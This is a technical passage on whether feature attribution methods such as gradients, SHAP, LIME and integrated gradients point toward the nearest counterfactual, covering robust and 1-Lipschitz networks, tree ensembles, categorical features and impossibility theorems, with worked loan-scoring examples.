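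Smoothing does not help with every kind of boundary. The gradient of the elliptical score is linear in the input, so averaging it over symmetric noise leaves it unchanged. At (0.4, 0), for example, the smoothed gradient is still (-0.2, 0), however much noise we add.

Wang and colleagues tested a deeper network, the 50-layer image classifier ResNet-50, on 500 images. The distance between the smoothed gradients at the input and at an adversarial example shrank as the noise increased. This fits the theorem, but averaging can also shorten gradients, which reduces the distance between them without changing the angle between them. Their search for adversarial examples also stopped only when fewer than 10% of the noisy copies kept their original prediction, so it probably went well past the smoothed model's boundary.

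### Taking the gradient at the boundary

If the gradient at the input is unreliable, we can compute it at the nearest boundary point instead. Wang and colleagues call this the boundary-based saliency map, or BSM:

BSM(x) = ∇f_c(x')

Here c is the predicted class and x' is the nearest adversarial example. With two classes and a single score, BSM is normal to the boundary, and its reverse is exactly the counterfactual direction unless x' is at a corner. But computing BSM requires finding x', and x' - x then gives the direction without any gradient.

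Their second method, boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), uses x' as the background for integrated gradients. For the applicant at (5, 3), BIG gives attributions of 0.97 and 4.03, which add up to her score of 5. When the score is linear, BIG's attributions are proportional to the squared weights, as CF-SHAP's are with the same background, so they don't show the direction of each change.

BIG nevertheless produced better pictures. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 1,500 ImageNet photographs in which a box marks the object. With a standard ResNet-50, 87% of the total attribution inside the box was positive for BIG, compared with 51% for integrated gradients from their usual background and 50% for both BSM and the plain gradient. This difference is partly built in, since squares cannot be negative. On a measure of how much of the positive attribution falls inside the box, BIG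 scored 0.54, integrated gradients 0.50, and BSM and the plain gradient 0.47 each. Moving the gradient to the boundary therefore did not improve either score. A tidy picture is weak evidence of a correct counterfactual direction, and vice versa.

### Several classes

With several classes, an input reaches the boundary between the predicted class a and a rival class b when the score difference f_a - f_b falls to zero. The normal to that boundary is therefore the difference between the two gradients, ∇f_a - ∇f_b. *Normal Alignment* (2026) uses this difference to describe the flat pieces of a ReLU network's boundary.

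The gradient of the predicted class alone can be quite different. Suppose the two scores are

f_a = 2x1 + x2 and f_b = 2x1 - x2 + 4

At (5, 3) the two class scores are 13 and 11, so the model predicts a. The gradient of f_a is (2, 1), so a saliency map would rank x1 first. But x1 raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect which is higher. The normal to the decision boundary is (0, 2), and the nearest counterfactual is (5, 2). The angle between the gradient of f_a and the normal is 63 degrees.

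With a third class, we also have to find which rival is nearest. Add f_c = -2x1 + x2 + 17, which is 10 at (5, 3). Class b is still the runner-up, trailing by 2 points, while c trails by 3. But the distance to the boundary with each rival is the gap in scores divided by the length of the difference in gradients. This is 2/2 = 1 for b and 3/4 for c, so the nearest counterfactual is in class c. Pal and colleagues define a margin for several classes as the score of the predicted class minus the highest rival score. The gradient of this margin involves only one rival, which at (5, 3) would be b rather than c.

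### Measured gaps in standard and robust networks

Wang and colleagues measured how far the plain gradient is from BSM in four ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attacker has altered within some limit. The limit was a Euclidean length of 3 for one of these three networks, and a change in any pixel value of 4/255 for another and 8/255 for the last. The table also gives the gap between ordinary integrated gradients and BIG, and the average distance at which their search found the boundary.

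| Training | Gradient to BSM | Integrated gradients to BIG | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.48 | 17.07 | 0.55 |
| Robust, Euclidean 3 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 2.62 |
| Robust, pixel 4/255 | 2.25 | 1.74 | 2.06 |
| Robust, pixel 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.45 | 1.95 |

The gap between the gradient and BSM is about 20 times smaller in the network with the Euclidean limit than in the standard one, although the boundary is almost five times further away. The gradients of robust networks change much less on the way to the boundary.

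But the gaps are Euclidean distances between vectors, so shorter gradients have smaller gaps even at the same angle. If the two networks have similar margins, the robust one loses the same amount of score over almost five times the distance, so its gradient should be about five times shorter along the way. This would explain part of the twentyfold reduction, but probably not all of it. Dividing each gap by the length of the gradient, or reporting cosines, would show whether the angles are smaller too.

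There are two further reasons not to read the gaps as errors in direction. First, BSM uses only the predicted class's score, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes. In the two-class example above, the gradient of f_a is (2, 1) at both the input and the boundary, so the measured gap would be zero even though both gradients are 63 degrees from the normal. Second, the search for the boundary succeeded on only 72% of images for the standard network and 74% for the one with the Euclidean limit. When it failed, it returned the last point of its first attack, which is not on the boundary.

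Within the standard network, gradients tended to fall more on the object when an image's gap was smaller. Two measures showed this tendency (correlations of 0.40 and 0.46), but two others did not. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks give clearer saliency maps because their gradients reflect nearby boundaries.

Walker and colleagues offer a different account of gradients in robust models. They study classifiers in which the gradient of each class's score at every training input x is a multiple of x, and prove that such a classifier has the largest possible distance to the boundary under certain constraints. However, they measure that distance on the local linear model, which may be wrong about the network for the reasons above. The difference between any two class gradients in such a classifier is also a multiple of x, so the local model's nearest counterfactual is a dimmer,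 brighter or inverted copy of the same image. The reversed attribution would point straight at that copy, but a user would learn little from either explanation beyond what the image already shows. In their experiments, real networks came closer to this pattern with more capacity and moved away from it with more data augmentation during training.

### Finding the nearest boundary

Finding the nearest counterfactual of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, as Wang and colleagues and Pal and colleagues both note, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. It is hard because any of a huge number of linear regions might contain a nearer piece of the boundary. Computing a reversed gradient takes one backward pass, so the problem would be easy if that always gave the nearest counterfactual.

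Approximate searches can return a counterfactual much farther away than the nearest one. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, Wang and colleagues used one standard gradient attack and found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.41 from the input. Adding a second attack reduced the average to 0.12. Researchers who use the first attack alone to define the counterfactual direction may be comparing the attribution with the wrong point.

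DASH, the search method of Pal and colleagues, handles the linear pieces by computing gradients at many points. It tries changes to single features, then takes gradient steps from the most promising of the resulting points. It then uses the local linear model at each point to compute a new step from the original input. In the loan example, the local model at (4, 2) is 2x1 + 5x2 - 18. Applied to the applicant at (5, 3), it gives her nearest counterfactual, (4.52, 1.79), which the gradient at her position does not lead to.

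Pal and colleagues tested the method on four tables of personal and financial data with networks of 2 to 32 layers. For networks of up to eight layers, they also ran exact solvers for up to 60 seconds per case. The solvers found a provably nearest counterfactual in 3,448 of 5,400 cases. In those cases, DASH came within 1% of the smallest distance 82.7% of the time. With Euclidean distance, it came within 5% in 95.9% of cases. This is good evidence that local gradients contain enough information for a search that combines many of them to get close to the nearest counterfactual. It does not show how good the first gradient is, and when two boundary points are almost equally near, a small error in distance can still accompany a large error in direction.

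The nearest counterfactual of a deep network can also change when the network is retrained. Black and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random seed or in one training example, and found that counterfactuals from one network failed on another up to 94% of the time. Moving the counterfactuals further past the boundary did not reliably fix this, because a step away from one boundary can lead toward another. Black and colleagues instead search for counterfactuals where the network is confident and its output changes slowly.

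### Networks with a slope of one

In the loan example with two linear scores, we can repair the gradient by dividing each score by the length of its weights before taking the smaller one. Every decision stays the same, and for refused applicants the new score equals the distance to the boundary. At (5, 3) the new score is 1.30 and its gradient is (0.37, 0.93), so the formula x - f(x) ∇f(x) gives (4.52, 1.79).

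Some researchers train neural networks to behave in this way. They start with a 1-Lipschitz network, whose score can never change by more than the distance moved:

|f(x) - f(z)| ≤ ||x - z||

The boundary must then be at least |f(x)| away from x. The step -f(x) ∇f(x) is never longer than |f(x)|, so if it ends on the boundary, it leads to the nearest counterfactual. Checking this takes one gradient and one evaluation of the network, and if the check succeeds, no search is needed.

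Limiting the slope is not sufficient by itself, because the slope also has to reach 1 on the way to the boundary. Halving the elliptical score makes it 1-Lipschitz everywhere inside the ellipse, but the gradient at (0.4, 0) still lies along the first axis.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use a loss that encourages this. For classes labelled y = 1 and y = -1 it is

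average of f over class -1 - average of f over class 1 + λ × average of max(0, m - y f(x))

The last term penalises inputs that are on the wrong side of the boundary or within a margin m of it. The first two push the scores of the classes as far apart as the limit on the slope allows. They come from optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another when the cost is the distance moved. The solution pairs each input with a partner in the other class. (The margin term changes the problem slightly, so that some inputs can count for more than others.)

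At the optimum, the scores of an input x and its partner z under the transport plan differ by exactly the distance between them. Since the slope cannot exceed 1, the score must fall at a rate of 1 throughout the path from x to z, so the gradient at x must point directly away from z. If the score is positive at x and negative at z, it reaches zero on this path at a distance of exactly f(x), and no point closer to x has a score of zero. Serrurier and colleagues therefore prove that the reversed gradient at x points both to z and to the nearest adversarial example, x - f(x) ∇f(x).

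The theorem assumes that training finds an exact optimum, that the input comes from the data distribution, and that the two classes are separated by a minimum distance ε with m < 2ε. The proof uses the last condition to ensure that every input is on the correct side of the boundary, but the condition is too weak for that. For example, with one training point per class, at 0 and 1 on a line, and m = 1.5, the score x - 1.25 achieves the lowest possible loss but is negative at both points. The argument works only if x and its partner receive different predictions. Serrurier and colleagues say their experiments suggest that the result probably also holds when the classes overlap.

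Their most direct test uses two classes shaped like concentric snowflakes. The steps given by the formula ended on the boundary learned by the network, as the theorem predicts. They also cite their group's earlier work, in which elaborate adversarial attacks on such networks were equivalent to a single gradient step.

The optimum is harder to approach on images. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), which trains with the same kind of loss, reports that the average length of the gradient on image datasets "struggles to exceed 0.3", whereas the theory requires 1. Where the gradient is that short, the theorem does not apply to the trained network, and the reversed gradient may or may not point to the nearest counterfactual. We could use the test above to check each image.

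For images, Serrurier and colleagues mostly report other measures. One is the correlation between the importance of groups of pixels and the fall in the score when random noise replaces them. For the plain gradient on ImageNet, this correlation was 0.240 with their network and 0.004 with an ordinary one. On photographs of cats and dogs, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.091 and 0.080. Their network's saliency maps also matched the parts of images that people consider important better than the maps from more than 100 other networks did. These results show that the gradients are more informative, but not that they point to the nearest counterfactual.

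Following the gradient past the boundary produced recognisable changes, such as turning a handwritten 0 into a 5 or closing the mouth in a photograph of a face. The changes were less clear on ImageNet. The researchers suggest this may be because it is difficult to define a transport plan for each pair of 1,000 classes. For networks with several classes, they train one score per class against all the others, so the boundary between two classes again depends on a difference of gradients. Their theorem for two classes does not cover this case.

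Better gradients may not be enough to make attributions useful, either. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis that includes work on 1-Lipschitz networks, reports that attribution methods helped users identify biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

The constraint reduces accuracy on some tasks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the 1-Lipschitz network matched an ordinary one at about 88.5%. It reached 96% on cats and dogs, compared with 98% for the ordinary network, and 67% on ImageNet, compared with 75%. Doubling its number of parameters raised the ImageNet figure to 70%. Training took three to six times as long as for the ordinary network, but making predictions took about the same amount of computation.

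## Categorical features and tree ensembles

A gradient describes the effect of a small change in a feature, but many features cannot change by a small amount. An applicant either has a past default or does not, and either rents her home or owns it. Decision trees cause a similar problem for numerical features, because a small change usually has no effect on a tree's output. In these cases, the smallest change that alters the prediction is a jump, and the gradient of the score may be zero or undefined.

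### Exclusive-or

Take a model with two binary features that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 0) the output is 1. If the background consists of all four possible inputs, the average output is 0.5. It is still 0.5 when only one feature takes its actual value, because the other is equally likely to be 0 or 1. SHAP therefore gives

φ_1 = ½ [0.5 - 0.5] + ½ [1 - 0.5] = 0.25

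and the same for x2.

Flipping either feature alone changes the output to 0, so there are two nearest counterfactuals, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first lowers x1 and the second raises x2. The reversed contributions, (-0.25, -0.25), have a cosine of 0.71 with the step to (0, 0) and -0.71 with the step to (1, 1). If we instead take the equal contributions to mean that both features should be flipped, we get (0, 1), where the output is still 1.

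No rule could convert these contributions into the correct direction for every input. If we explain the predicted class each time, both features get 0.25 at all four inputs, but the nearest counterfactuals of (0, 0) raise a feature and those of (1, 1) lower one.

Using counterfactuals as the background helps only partly. With (1, 1) as the background, the contributions are (0, 1), which correctly pick out x2, and CF-SHAP's trend indicates that x2 should increase. With both counterfactuals in the background, the trends are to lower x1 and raise x2, and following both again leads to (0, 1). LIME does no better, since both coefficients are zero if its indicators record whether each feature keeps its value and all samples are weighted equally.

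### Codes for categories

A binary feature has only one alternative value, but a renter whose housing could also be "own" or "other" has two. A single signed number for housing cannot indicate which of the two she should change to.

Models usually represent a three-category feature with one-hot encoding, which uses three columns, exactly one of which is 1. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) treats this as a constraint on what a person can do, because switching off the "rent" column means switching on another. A reversed gradient does not account for this constraint.

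The gradient is also partly arbitrary. Suppose owning adds 0 to a risk score, renting adds 1 and other housing adds 3. We can subtract 1 from all three weights and add 1 to the constant without changing any scores. This changes the weights from (0, 1, 3) to (-1, 0, 2) and turns the gradient by about 32 degrees. Only differences between the weights matter, such as the drop of 1 when a renter becomes an owner.

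### The boundaries of trees and forests

A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is x1 above 4?" and gives the same output to every input that reaches the same leaf. Lucic and Haned (2019), in *FOCUS*, write its output as

T(y | x) = Σ over leaves j of t_j(x) × T(y | j)

where t_j(x) is 1 if x reaches leaf j and 0 otherwise, and T(y | j) is that leaf's probability for class y. Each t_j is a product of threshold tests, so the output is constant inside a box and jumps at its sides. A forest averages many trees, which makes the boxes smaller but leaves the gradient at zero almost everywhere. Integrated gradients then gives every feature a contribution of zero even if the score differs from the background's, so it loses completeness.

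Suppose a forest approximates the loan rule 2x1 + x2 ≤ 8 by granting a loan when x2 ≤ 8 - 2⌈x1⌉, where ⌈x1⌉ is x1 rounded up. Its boundary is a staircase whose outer corners, including (2, 4), (3, 2) and (4, 0), lie on the line 2x1 + x2 = 8. The nearest counterfactual for the applicant at (5, 3) is still (3, 2). The step from (5, 3) to (3, 2) is diagonal, although every side of the staircase is horizontal or vertical.

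Closer to the boundary, the direction to the nearest counterfactual depends on the individual stairs. An applicant at (3.2, 2) only needs to lower x1 by 0.2, and one at (3.9, 0.5) only needs to lower x2 by 0.5. Under the linear rule, both would lower x1 twice as far as x2. A forest can therefore approximate a smooth boundary well and still have counterfactual directions near it that are quite different from those of the smooth boundary.

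SHAP with a fixed background cannot reflect these changes in direction, because its contributions depend only on which side of each threshold the applicant is on. If the forest tests x1 at whole numbers and x2 at even numbers, applicants at (5, 3), (4.2, 2.2) and (4.1, 3.9) get identical contributions, but their shortest steps to a counterfactual are (-2, -1), (-1.2, -0.2) and (-2.1, 0).

### Smoothed versions of a tree

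FOCUS makes gradient search possible by replacing every threshold test with a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. This produces a smooth copy of the model that approaches the original as the sigmoids' steepness σ grows, but steeper sigmoids do not necessarily give a more useful gradient.

Suppose a tree grants a loan only if x1 is at most 4 and x2 is at most 1. For an applicant at (5, 3), the shortest step to approval is (-1, -2). If a smooth copy of the tree replaces each split with a sigmoid of steepness σ, its reversed gradient at that point is proportional to (-0.83, -1) for σ = 1, and its direction approaches that of (-1, -1) as σ grows. The gradient also shrinks toward zero, because the copy approaches the tree, whose output is constant around (5, 3).

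FOCUS searches for 1,000 iterations instead of relying on this one gradient, and it keeps checking the original model's prediction. After removing categorical features from the data, Lucic and Haned found valid counterfactuals for every case in all 42 of their experimental settings, although in some settings the copies agreed with the original models on as few as 70% of cases.

They also compared FOCUS with Feature Tweaking, which changes an input just enough to reach a different leaf of one tree. In an ensemble this often fails because the other trees can outvote the one that changed, but for a single tree it should find a counterfactual close to the nearest one. On single trees, FOCUS's counterfactuals were on average 11% to 19% further from the input in Euclidean distance than Feature Tweaking's on three datasets, and about equally far on the fourth. A search on a smoothed tree can therefore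 miss the nearest counterfactual by a noticeable margin.

LIME smooths a forest too. If it samples numerical values from a normal distribution around the input, its coefficients approach the gradient of the forest's average score under that noise. Garreau and von Luxburg show that if LIME bins the values instead, its explanation of a tree is a weighted sum of its explanations of the tree's boxes, after those boxes are cut along the bin edges. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that when trees test for words, LIME's coefficients are larger for words near the root, although removing a word tested near a leaf can also change the prediction.

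### What the results on forests measure

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.936 on the half-moons data. This measures agreement between two smoothed versions of the forest, one from LIME and one from the neural surrogate. Because the two methods smooth the forest differently, their agreement is evidence of its broad shape. It is weaker evidence about the forest's own nearest counterfactuals, especially for inputs close to the boundary.

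*EMAP*, the earlier version of their paper, includes a second example in which the agreement is much lower. A straight line separates the two classes, except for a small cluster from one class that lies on the other's side. The forest had an F-score of 0.910, and the surrogate reproduced 93.5% of its labels. Over 1,100 points, the mean cosine between LIME's explanations and the reversed perturbations was 0.688. This is below the 0.81 we would expect from vectors that agree on the signs of two features and are otherwise unrelated.

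In the cluster, LIME's vectors followed the general trend of the data, while the perturbations were very short and partly wrong. The short perturbations indicate low confidence, but a mean angle of about 45 degrees between the two also shows that the claimed match failed, even on data with only two continuous features.

The surrogate adds some uncertainty of its own. The researchers first used its gradient directly, but the resulting directions changed on retraining and were unstable along the boundary. Adding the perturbation network reduced this problem, and the directions from two runs on the handwritten digits had a mean cosine of 0.95 with each other.

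Exact methods could replace both approximations. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares four kinds of solver that find provably nearest counterfactuals for forests and boosted trees, with mixed feature types and several distance measures. Researchers could use these solvers to test whether attributions for a forest point toward its true nearest counterfactuals.

### Sampling a new category

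For categorical features, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues replace the old category with a new one instead of adding a perturbation. For a feature with K categories, their network outputs K log-probabilities, log π_1 to log π_K. If we add independent noise g_k from a Gumbel distribution to each and take the largest, we draw category k with probability π_k. Taking the largest is not differentiable, so training uses the Gumbel-Softmax approximation:

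y_k = exp((log π_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ over j of exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

As the temperature τ approaches zero, y approaches a one-hot vector. For larger τ, y is a blend of categories, and the error can flow back through it to the network.

Categories also have their own penalty:

η × Σ over categorical features of ½ |x_i - p_i|

Here x_i and p_i are the one-hot vectors for the old and new categories. Any change of category alters two entries by 1 each, so it always adds η to the distance. For example, changing from married to widowed adds the same distance as changing from married to divorced.

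The researchers tested this on part of the Adult census data, with three numerical features, scaled to unit variance, and five categorical ones. A random forest with an F-score of 0.81 predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The surrogate's accuracy was 0.882, compared with 0.98 on the half-moons and the digits. The adversarial accuracy was 0.853, but the paper does not specify whether this counts changes in the surrogate's prediction or the forest's. If it counts the surrogate's, fewer of the perturbations may have changed the forest's prediction.

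The paper gives three examples, each with one change of category:

| Category change | Age | Years of education | Weekly hours | Predicted income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: Black to White | 36 to 40.5 | 9 to 9 | 40 to 42.7 | Rises |
| Sex: female to male | 32 to 39.8 | 9 to 5 | 40 to 42 | Rises |
| Occupation: managerial to sales | 31 to 39.7 | 11 to 5.3 | 40 to 41.8 | Falls |

In the second example, education falls from 9 to 5 years while predicted income rises. If we reverse the perturbation to get an attribution, her four extra years of education count toward a low income. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues suggest that correlations between features in the forest's boundary cause this, and leave the exact mechanism to further work.

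The third example suggests another explanation. Its numerical changes are almost the same as those in the second, but predicted income moves in the opposite direction. Perhaps the change of category is mostly responsible for the new prediction in both cases, and the penalty is too weak to remove unnecessary numerical changes. We could check by restoring the woman's nine years of education and running the forest again. If it still predicted a high income, the fall in education would be unnecessary and the perturbation would not be minimal.

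The examples in *EMAP* involve other people, and each changes two to four categories. In every example, education moves in the same direction as predicted income. Neither version compares the perturbations for this dataset with LIME or SHAP.

### Comparing age with a category

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues raise the question of how to compare changes in categorical and numerical features, such as whether the first example's change of four and a half years in age is bigger than its change of race. In their method, the answer depends on the penalties, which were η = 2.0 for categories and λ = 0.1 for numerical features. They chose a much larger η because the network otherwise changed so many categories that its output was uninformative.

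If the numerical penalty uses the squared length, one change of category adds the same penalty as moving a numerical feature by √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations. For age, that is roughly 60 years. (*EMAP* prints the penalty without the square, which would make it 20 standard deviations.) The nearest counterfactual depends on this weighting, which neither the forest nor the data determines.

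To see how much, add a past default z, either 0 or 1, to the loan score:

f = 2x1 + x2 + 5z - 13

An applicant at (5, 3) with a past default scores 5. She can reach zero either by the step (-2, -1), which has length 2.24, or by having no default (z = 0). If changing z counts as a distance of more than 2.24, her nearest counterfactual changes only the numerical features. If it counts as less, her nearest counterfactual changes only z. These two directions are perpendicular. If we treat z as continuous, the gradient is (2, 1, 5) regardless of the distance assigned to changing z. The negative gradient has a cosine of 0.41 with the numerical direction and 0.91 with the z direction.

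*EMAP* proposes measuring changes of category by distance in a learned embedding, where similar categories lie close together. This would distinguish small changes of category from large ones, but someone would still have to choose how many years of age equal one unit of that distance.

The right exchange rate also depends on the purpose. An applicant cannot change her race, so for recourse a change of race should count as infinitely distant. For an audit, a counterfactual that changes only race may be the most important one. Lucic and Haned similarly argue for keeping features such as age in counterfactual explanations, because people may want to contest a model's use of them.

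### Feature responsiveness scores

Cheon and colleagues avoid the exchange rate by considering one feature at a time. Their responsiveness score is the share of permitted changes to a feature that produce the desired prediction:

μ_j = Pr(f(x + a) = target | a is a permitted change to feature j)

Changing one feature can also change another. An applicant who builds a longer account history, for instance, also gets older. In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused credit. Having two loans or none would get her approved, but having one would not, so the score for loans is 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so its score is 1. Age has a score of 0 because she cannot change it.

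In the exclusive-or example, both features have a score of 1. As the scores correctly indicate, changing either feature alone changes the output, but changing both restores the original output.

US lenders often use SHAP or LIME to choose the "principal reasons" they must give to rejected applicants. Cheon and colleagues tested lists of the four highest-scoring features on three credit datasets. For a logistic regression on HELOC, 77.3% of SHAP's lists and 92.7% of LIME's contained no feature that could change the decision by itself.

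On the HELOC data, only 41.0% of the rejected applicants could get approved by changing one feature. Another 36.8% needed to change several, and 22.2% could not get approved by any permitted change. SHAP's lists included a useful feature for 22.7% of applicants, when a perfect list could have done so for 41.0%. Excluding features that nobody can change raised SHAP's figure only to 29.7%. The gap was much wider on the German credit data, at 0% for SHAP compared with 74.2% for a perfect list.

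Random forests gave similar results. The first version of *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) reports that 34.6% of applicants rejected by a forest trained on HELOC could get approved by changing one feature. SHAP's lists included a useful feature for 21.8% of rejected applicants, and LIME's did for 14.9%.

This is strong evidence that a high attribution does not guarantee recourse, but it does not directly test whether the attribution points toward the nearest counterfactual. In the original loan example, if x2 cannot be negative, x2 has zero responsiveness for the applicant at (5, 3), even though her nearest counterfactual lowers x2.

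A further test with XGBoost and continuous features shows the effect of tree boundaries more clearly. One applicant was using 99% of her available credit. She would be approved if she reduced this to between 65.1% and 67.7%, or to below 50.4%, but not if she stopped at 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would lead to approval was a drop of at least 581. A negative contribution to refusal from his income would wrongly suggest raising it.

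## Whether any attribution method can give the direction for every model

Each failure so far involved a particular attribution and a particular kind of model, so these failures don't rule out a method that always gives the right direction. Two papers prove more general limits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that, at any input, SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods can give identical attributions for models that behave in opposite ways nearby. Fokkema and colleagues show that for some models, no attribution can both vary continuously with the input and always point toward a change that helps the user. Their result covers every attribution method, but it only guarantees a failure at one or more inputs.

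### Two lenders with the same contributions

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to any attribution that satisfies two axioms. The first is completeness, measured here against the average score over the background. The second, which they call linearity, applies to models that are sums of one-feature functions, f(x) = f_1(x1) + ... + f_d(x_d). It requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. These functions can be curved, despite the axiom's name. Integrated gradients and the interventional version of SHAP satisfy both axioms.

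For a model of this kind, the two axioms leave no choice about the attribution:

φ_i = f_i(x_i) - average of f_i over the background

This formula does not include the slope of f_i near the applicant. If the model has only one feature, completeness alone gives the same formula, so the attribution shows whether the score is above or below average, but not which way to change the feature.

Suppose one lender uses the usual score, 2x1 + x2 - 8, and a second lender uses

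f = 4x1 + x2 - 12 if x1 is below 4

f = 12 - 2x1 + x2 if x1 is 4 or more

Both lenders give the applicant at (5, 3) a score of 5 and refuse her. With the average applicant at (2, 2) as the only background input, SHAP evaluates each lender's score at (2, 2), (5, 2), (2, 3) and (5, 3). Both lenders' scores at these points are -2, 4, -1 and 5, so SHAP gives contributions of (6, 1) for both. Integrated gradients also gives (6, 1).

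The applicant's nearest counterfactual is (3, 2) for the first lender and (7, 2) for the second. She should lower x1 for the first lender and raise it for the second, but no rule that uses only her contributions can distinguish the two cases. If she reverses her contributions at the second lender, her score first climbs to 6.8, and she reaches approval after a distance of 2.68, compared with 2.24 to the nearest counterfactual.

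### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. A user considers two possible behaviours of the model within a distance δ of the applicant's value of one feature, such as rising and falling. She sees the attribution and decides which behaviour is present, with the help of a coin if she likes. The test's specificity is its lowest probability of accepting the first behaviour among all models that have it. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting the first behaviour among all models that have the second. For any complete and linear attribution, the theorem gives

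specificity ≤ 1 - sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin achieves equality, so no test based on the attribution beats guessing in this worst-case sense.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the background lies outside the neighbourhood. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a piecewise-linear function outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet this last condition, but linear models do not because their behaviour near the applicant determines their behaviour everywhere.

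The proof changes the model only away from the input being explained. For example, we can keep the first lender's score wherever x1 is at least 4 and let its slope in x1 be β below that. The contribution of x1 for the applicant at (5, 3) is then 2 + 2β. This is 6 for the original slope of 2, 0 for a slope of -1, and -6 for a slope of -4, even though the score is unchanged within one unit of her x1. We can produce any contribution by choosing β.

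We can do the same for a model whose output falls near the applicant, giving it the same attribution as one whose output rises. A test that uses only the attribution therefore rejects the first behaviour with the same probability q for both models. Its specificity is at most 1 - q and its sensitivity is at most q, so the two sum to at most 1, which proves the inequality.

The failure comes from the background, not from how SHAP divides credit for interactions. The models in this proof have no interactions between features.

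In the proof, the background is also fixed before the model is chosen, so the proof does not cover CF-SHAP, which uses the model's own counterfactuals as its background. But CF-SHAP also gives the same contributions, (4, 1), at both lenders. Only its trends show that x1 should fall at one lender and rise at the other.

### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not establish how often an attribution misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues first consider a simple class of one-feature models, f(x) = axⁿ - x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time if the average of xⁿ over the background is between ½ and 1.

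The proof also assumes that x averages to zero over the background, a condition missing from the proposition. If n is 2 and the whole background is at 0.8, the stated condition holds but the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. The result is therefore more useful as an example of a background far from the input than as a description of backgrounds in general.

The experiments are more useful because they test networks that people might train in practice. They cover five tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction, and recorded whether raising it or lowering it gave the higher average output. They checked whether the attribution predicted this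 result and, in a second task, whether it could identify the features to which the output was most sensitive.

SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, its smoothed version SmoothGrad, and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. The experiments used the version of LIME that estimates weights, sampling numerical values around the input without binning them. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

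Integrated gradients generally did worse with each feature's mean as the background than with its minimum. This may be because, in the formula for a linear score, w_i (x_i - m_i), the difference x_i - m_i can reverse the sign of the weight when m_i is the mean, but not when it is the minimum, since no applicant is below the minimum. Both backgrounds still often gave results near guessing, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know in advance which background is right.

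These tests require only the sign of one feature's effect, whereas the claim that an attribution is the reverse of the counterfactual direction concerns the whole vector. An attribution that cannot give the signs therefore cannot give the vector either. But the gradient's success on tabular data shows that trained networks are not arbitrary members of their class and may be nearly linear over short distances.

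### How far a gradient can be trusted

Bilodeau and colleagues contrast these methods with the gradient, which they prove can detect whether a model responds to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough. Their proof chooses the size of the neighbourhood after the model. The proposition instead fixes one size for a whole class of models, and this isn't possible for every class. For any fixed radius, one model can be flat throughout the neighbourhood while another has the same zero gradient at the input but rises steeply a little further out. The proposition therefore needs a limit on how fast gradients can change. Wang and colleagues needed the same limit for their bound relating the gradient at an input to the normal at its nearest boundary point.

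Instead of reading the answer off an attribution, a user can query the model. Suppose a feature either has no effect on the output or changes it by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, and the output cannot change faster than L per unit. A response of size ε cannot then be an arbitrarily narrow spike. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random evaluations can achieve a specificity of 1 and

sensitivity = 1 - (1 - 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

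With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, so five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, the fraction is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, and a sensitivity of 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations.

They advise defining the task first and then solving it directly. If the task is to find the counterfactual direction, this means searching for the nearest counterfactual. An attribution can help guide the search, as gradients do in DASH, but then it no longer replaces the search.

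### Recourse sensitivity

Fokkema and colleagues allow a method to compute its attribution in any way, including by taking a gradient, averaging over coalitions, or searching exhaustively. They require only that the attribution help the user.

To define this, they assume that a user at x can move to any y within a distance δ that also satisfies some constraints, such as leaving her age alone. A utility function u(x, y) measures what she gains from the move, and she is satisfied if it reaches a threshold τ. She might want a particular class, a score higher by some amount, or twice the present probability. An attribution is recourse sensitive if, for every user with at least one satisfactory option,

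φ(x) = α(y - x) for some α > 0 and some satisfactory y within reach

This attribution points toward the change, so if the model scores refusal, the candidate is the negative gradient. The definition allows the vector to have any length and to point to any satisfactory y, not only the nearest. If the user has no options, the vector can be anything.

The attribution y - x, which points from the input x to its nearest counterfactual y, is always recourse sensitive. If y is within reach, the attribution points to it, and if y is out of reach, so is every other satisfactory input. Recourse sensitivity alone is therefore easy to achieve. It becomes difficult when we also want the attribution to be continuous, so that small differences between applicants cannot cause large jumps in their explanations.

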